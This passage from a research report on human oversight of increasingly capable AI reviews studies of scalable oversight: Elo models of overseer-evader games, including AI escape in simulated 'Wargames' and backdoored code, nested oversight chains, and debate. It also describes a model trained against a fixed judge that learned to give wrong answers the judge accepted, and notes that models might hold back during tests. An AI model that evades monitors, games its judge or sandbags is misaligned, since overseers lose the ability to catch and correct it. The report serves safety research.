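*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 other experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse where the AI was better.

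Most of those AI systems were older types. The same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) that covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found and analysed the papers, with only small checks by people. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

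The 2024 results are relevant to the protective window because they suggest that people tend to make an honest system's work worse once AI systems are very capable, which is also when vetoes matter most. A company that measured only average performance would therefore have a reason to remove human reviewers at about the time it started to need them.

But average performance is a poor measure of a veto. The discerning reviewer in the earlier table judges 89.5 of every 100 proposals correctly, while approving everything would be correct for 95. She lowers the average, but she stops four of the five harmful proposals. If approving a harmful proposal does much more damage than rejecting a good one, her veto is well worth having.

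The experiments also used AI systems that weren't trying to deceive anyone. People's losses came from rejecting good advice and accepting unintentional mistakes. A system that deliberately made errors its reviewer was likely to accept could make the reviewer do considerably worse, and average results from honest systems don't show how much worse.

### Experts, long plans and high stakes

None of these studies tested experienced specialists against an AI system that was trying to get harmful work past them. The experts who reviewed *EduPanel*'s ratings faced planted mistakes, and most of the other judges were students, freelancers or people recruited online. Specialists might do much better, as the advanced programmers did, and they could spend a month on a decision instead of twenty minutes.

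Judges in these experiments worked on small tasks involving a factual claim, a question about a story, or a function of a few lines. Nobody had to judge a plan with hundreds of parts that could be harmless separately and dangerous together. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the wider field, where controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. Industry experience can't yet provide the missing evidence. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used methods such as debate in production.

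Wrong answers were also common, usually between a quarter and half, and participants often knew to expect them. An engineer who sees one harmful proposal every three months would have much less reason to look closely, but she would know that a mistake could black out a region. One participant in the programming study said he would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

The largest difference between these experiments and the situation this report considers is the ability of the AI. The systems tested knew more than their judges about the questions, but specialists could still settle every answer, so the researchers could score the judges. For a system far above human level, there might be nobody who could supply the right answers, at least until the consequences appeared. Any estimate of how well people would check such a system has to extrapolate from cases where the gap between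 the AI and its judges is smaller.

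## How fast checking fails as the gap grows, and how wide the window is

How well reviewers catch one AI system's harmful proposals is a safer guide to how they will do against the next if checking gets worse slowly as systems improve. A slow decline also gives people a chance to notice that they are missing more harmful proposals and respond. If checking fails suddenly, reviewers who did well against one system could be nearly useless against its successor.

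*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how fast checking fails as the capability gap grows by having AI models of different abilities play against each other. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable AI system.

### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

In each game, one model is the overseer, which tries to prevent a bad outcome, and another is the evader, which tries to bring it about. Both get an Elo rating, a score for playing strength borrowed from chess, in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the evader's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

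1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer rated 100 points lower wins 36% of games, one rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

The discerning reviewer in the earlier table stopped 80% of harmful proposals, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points. If AI systems became 241 points better at getting past her and she did not improve, she would stop 50%. After a further gain of 241 points, she would stop 20%.

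These ratings measure skill at one task, and a model's general ability may grow faster or slower than that skill. Engels and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve that has two plateaus. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't raise its rating. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating rises by α points for every point of general ability. Above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, so more general ability doesn't help.

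They tested this curve on a simple game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token and then always leaving a multiple of five. The weakest models played badly, play improved steadily with ability, and the models that had found the winning strategy all did equally well. A child who knows the strategy and moves first would beat a superintelligence, because extra ability doesn't help the other side here, just as it doesn't with computer-checked proofs.

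The model can't show whether checking fails suddenly, because part of the answer is built into it. The Elo formula is a smooth curve, and the line between the plateaus has corners but no jumps, so oversight can collapse quickly only if that line is steep. If an evader gains one task point for each point of general ability, the overseer's success rate falls from 90% to 10% over about 760 points of general ability, or about 380 if the evader gains two.

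### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

| Game | The overseer's task | What happened as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must find the one who is secretly working against them | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
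| Debate | A judge must choose the right answer after two models argue | Judges improved, debaters stayed about the same |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Both sides improved, evaders faster |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | Monitors improved, evaders stayed about the same |

In three of the four games, greater general ability helped overseers more than evaders. This is encouraging if overseers improve along with the systems they oversee, as AI monitors might, but much less so if the overseer is a person whose ability stays the same.

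Backdoor Code is the game closest to the engineer's situation, but its results are more complicated than the table suggests. More capable models won more often because more of their harmful programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely to escape notice than those of less capable models. This may not hold for real software, since the programs were short and Engels and colleagues say the harmful parts were often obvious to people.

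The score for this game also doesn't measure whether the overseer lets good programs through, which a veto has to do as well as stop harmful ones. An overseer that flagged every program would never lose, so a high rating doesn't establish that an overseer can tell harmful programs from good ones.

The 14 models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, is far behind the models of late 2026. Their general ratings span only 274 points. They played the evader because they were instructed to, and a model that had developed its own aims in training might behave differently.

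### When a chain of overseers helps

People could oversee the most capable system indirectly, by having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, then using that model to oversee the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate the chance that every step succeeds. Leike's levels of assistance follow a similar idea.

Suppose people want to oversee a system that is 400 points above their trusted model in general ability, and that each side's task skill rises one point for every point of general ability. Suppose also that the task gap is zero, so the stronger system is exactly as good at evading as the trusted model is at catching it. If the trusted model oversees the system directly, it has a 50% chance of success.

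With two steps, the trusted model first oversees a system 200 points above it. That system is 200 points worse at evading than the final one, so the overseer has a 76% chance of success. If it succeeds, the middle system oversees the final one, again with a 76% chance. Both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, each has an 82% chance, and all three succeed 56% of the time. With four, the total falls to 52%. The total falls because the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step easier.

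The general formula, where G is the gap in general ability, D is the task gap and n is the number of steps, is

(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n).

The example works out well only because the task strongly favours the overseer. If the two models had equal general ability, the overseer would lead by 400 points and win 91% of the time. The next table keeps the general gap at 400 points and varies the lead the overseer would have at equal ability.

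| Overseer's lead at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

If the task favours neither side, splitting the gap brings each contest closer to even but never gives the overseer better than even odds. Two steps are then worse than one, because she has to win both contests. If the task gives her a 200-point lead, two steps are barely worthwhile. Chaining can therefore help only where oversight already works well between equals.

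Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in the four games at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins. All four figures fall further as the gap widens, with Debate's approaching 50%.

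These estimates extend straight lines well beyond the 274 points that the models covered, so they are far less precise than their decimal places imply. The calculation also treats each step as independent. If all the models in a chain came from similar training, they might all miss the same kind of harmful behaviour.

A more basic difficulty is that when an overseer wins a game by catching a harmful program, it exposes the AI that wrote the program but doesn't make that AI trustworthy. Before that AI can oversee anything, people need to retrain it and confirm that the retraining worked. The games don't measure how often people would succeed at this.

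### How weak a judge can be

Researchers have also tested AI judges of different strengths to find out when debate stops helping them. In an early study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on every set, but it did much less well when compared with letting the judges answer without help.

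When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the weakest judge did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Of the two judges between these in strength, GPT-3.5 gained a little and the other showed no clear change. Debate seems not to help judges that are too weak to follow it or strong enough to do well without it.

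The same study found that more persuasive debaters led to slightly more accurate judgements, which suggests that a wider gap between debaters and judges does not always make checking harder.

Elasky and Nakasako reported discouraging results in early 2026. They let debaters choose their own positions on coding and reasoning tasks, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. The judges accepted what they read too readily. On one set of coding tasks, when both debaters had written faulty programs, a small GPT-5 judge recognised this only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the two had defended their programs separately. Reading two confident debaters' replies to each other apparently led the judge to conclude that one of them must be right. Showing the judge the programs without any arguments worked at least as well in nearly every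 comparison.

The same researchers got better results with stronger models and a different procedure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. The procedure helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, the kind of error a veto is meant to prevent.

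Debate succeeded only in pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the pairings where debate failed, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had done its own checking in 67–82% of those given without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those given with one. These pairings suggest there may be something like a threshold below which a judge stops checking and only repeats the critic's claims. But five pairings are too few to locate it, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

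Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics and reports gains in five of eight pairings. But in the strongest pairing on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that even the better judges are largely rubber-stamping the critic. If so, the judge has formal authority and the critic has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, and a critic that argued for approving harmful work could turn the gain into a loss.

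A commenter objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't really debating, and that the study's measure of accuracy might favour debate. The researchers agreed that their procedure isn't adversarial. They recalculated the results as the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, which is zero for any judge who guesses. All five gains remained significant.

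### What training does to a fixed judge

In those studies, the debaters were not specially trained to persuade their judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge, which stayed the same throughout, accepted its answer.

Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers also trained a critic to attack the answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model whose rewards came from the true answers.

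The model started slightly below the judge in mathematical ability and then overtook it, so the judge failed against a system that was only moderately better. The point at which checking fails therefore depends on both the gap in ability and how long the system has trained against a particular reviewer's mistakes.

To test a weaker judge, the researchers stopped theirs from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fifty words. Its reliability fell faster, but adding a rebuttal to the debate made up for much of the loss. With the rebuttal, its reliability fell about as fast as the ordinary judge's had with a single critique, though from a lower starting point. This looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden collapse, and it suggests that a better procedure can postpone failure.

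But in early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge, so the researchers limited its word count. They think debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. A word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The best procedure may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better this way on average, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

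### Why a weak model is an imperfect substitute for a person

Nearly all studies of how checking changes with the gap use AI judges. These judges are cheap, and researchers can easily replace one with a slightly stronger or weaker one, which they can't do with people.

People and AI judges have performed differently in studies that tested both. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people were right 88% of the time after debates between the most persuasive models, and AI judges 76%. With a single adviser, the figures were 78% and 54%. In a more recent study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. These comparisons suggest that experiments with AI judges may underestimate how well people can follow an argument.

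Results from AI judges may overestimate people in other ways, because an AI judge can read a thousand proposals without getting tired and doesn't lose its skill from lack of practice. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) warns that an AI judge may be a poor imitation of a person on subjective questions, where a judge's existing beliefs matter more.

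The judge and the system it judges also tend to be similar. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that their two models had similar designs and training, and that people facing a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic and judge always came from the same model family. A judge might understand a similar model's arguments unusually well, or it might miss the same errors.

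We have little human evidence for correcting these results. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to extend human oversight to the large volumes of work that AI systems produce in automated research.

### Chess teams of people and computers

In chess, people worked for years with systems that played better than they did. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held "freestyle" tournaments in which people could consult chess programs (engines) during the game. Teams of people and engines did better than the best people or the best engines alone. Players reported that they had worked out where their judgement was better than the engine's, even though the engine was stronger overall.

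So people could still improve an engine's play about a decade after one beat the world champion. Engines are much stronger now, and players generally expect that overruling a leading engine will make its play worse.

It is hard to say exactly when people stopped helping chess engines play better. Another engine can grade the moves of both teams and engines to compare them, but *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* points out that this can introduce bias. Its author had graded moves with Rybka 3, and many of the freestyle teams had used earlier versions of that engine. He repeated the work with Stockfish 4. His comparison also included engines from the five years after the last tournament, which put the human teams at a disadvantage.

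Chess is more favourable to the human partner than most work with AI. The rules are fixed, each game soon has a clear result, and an engine recommends the move it rates highest rather than disguising a losing one. A player could therefore learn from thousands of games which advice to trust, whereas a misaligned system might give good advice until the stakes were high and then give bad advice.

In another respect, chess may make human checks look less useful than they are, because average quality of play, like average accuracy, is a poor measure of a veto's value. A person who made an engine slightly weaker overall might still catch a serious fault in it, if it had one she could recognise.

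### How wide the window is in capability

We can use the Elo formula to calculate the width of the protective window. Suppose the engineer would catch 80% of harmful proposals from the weakest system that could cause a regional blackout, and that her check stops being worthwhile when it catches fewer than 20%. The window is then 482 task points wide. It is equally wide in general ability if AI systems gain one point of skill at getting past her for each point of general ability, and half as wide if they gain two.

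AI assistance could widen the window. If improving AI tools raised the engineer's skill by half a point for every point the systems gained, the gap would grow half as fast and the window would be twice as wide. If her skill kept pace with the systems, the window would have no upper end, which is roughly what defenders of debate hope for. Bainbridge worried that people lose skill when they lose practice, and that decline would narrow the window even if the AI stayed the same.

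There could also be no window. If the weakest system able to cause a blackout could already get 85% of its harmful proposals past her, she would catch only 15%, below the 20% standard.

A 20% failure rate makes sense only for damage that people can repair. For a single irreversible change to the grid, people might require a 99% success rate. Moving from 80% to 99% success takes another 557 Elo points, so the same reviewer could be safely inside the window for small changes and far outside it for large ones.

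### How long the window might last

Even a window that spans a wide range of capability can pass quickly. If systems gained 200 points a year, they would cross the engineer's 482 points in about two years and five months. At 800 points a year, it would take about seven months.

AI companies are trying to speed up their own research with AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

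These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast AI improves. If progress depends mainly on large experiments that take months to run, doing the rest of the work faster may not speed it up much. If it depends mainly on ideas and code, AI could speed it up a lot. Either way, as AI does more of the work, people understand less of the research from having done it themselves.

Developers can also slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two to three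 weeks of delay.

The difference makes sense because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and other companies can keep training their models. Under Carlsmith's plan to stay in a safe range for as long as possible, one company's pause therefore adds very little time unless others join it.

The six weeks may still be worth more than three days to the people who check Anthropic's own models, because they can spend the whole period improving their methods before the next model arrives. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. A reviewer who judged 16 proposals a day would see 224 in that time. If all were harmless, and she was certain to recognise a harmful one, she could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.3% of the model's proposals were harmful. Automated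 tests could cover far more cases, but they would catch only harms that software can recognise.

Engels and colleagues give a formula for how repeated risks add up. If oversight fails with probability p each time people have to extend it to a new system, and this happens once every period τ, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

τ · ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

If oversight has a 10% chance of failing with each new system, the chance that it has not yet failed drops to half after about 6.6 systems. This half-life is a little over three years if a new system arrives every six months, and about 13 months if one arrives every two months. These figures assume that any failure is permanent and that the chance of failure stays the same. If each new system is harder to oversee than the last, the half-life is shorter.

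### Why none of this gives a date

To turn these calculations into a date, someone would need to know how capable a system must be to do serious harm, how quickly its skill at getting past people grows, how much checking is enough, and how fast AI will improve. Researchers have measured the growth in that skill only in simple games, with AI overseers in place of people. The engineer's window was calculated with invented numbers for all four.

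General ability isn't a single quantity either. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A system's work could be too advanced for people to check in one field and still easy to check in another. Chatbot Arena ratings are a particularly rough guide to ability, because they record which answers people prefer, and people may prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one.

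An organisation could at least track how well its own reviewers do by planting harmful proposals written by each new model and counting how many they catch. Suppose they caught 80% with one model and 70% with the next. If each later model improved by the same number of Elo points, the formula predicts that they would catch about 58% and then 44% with the next two. These tests would give some warning of a slow decline, but not of a sudden one. The results would also be too optimistic if the models held back in the tests, making their harmful proposals easier to catch.
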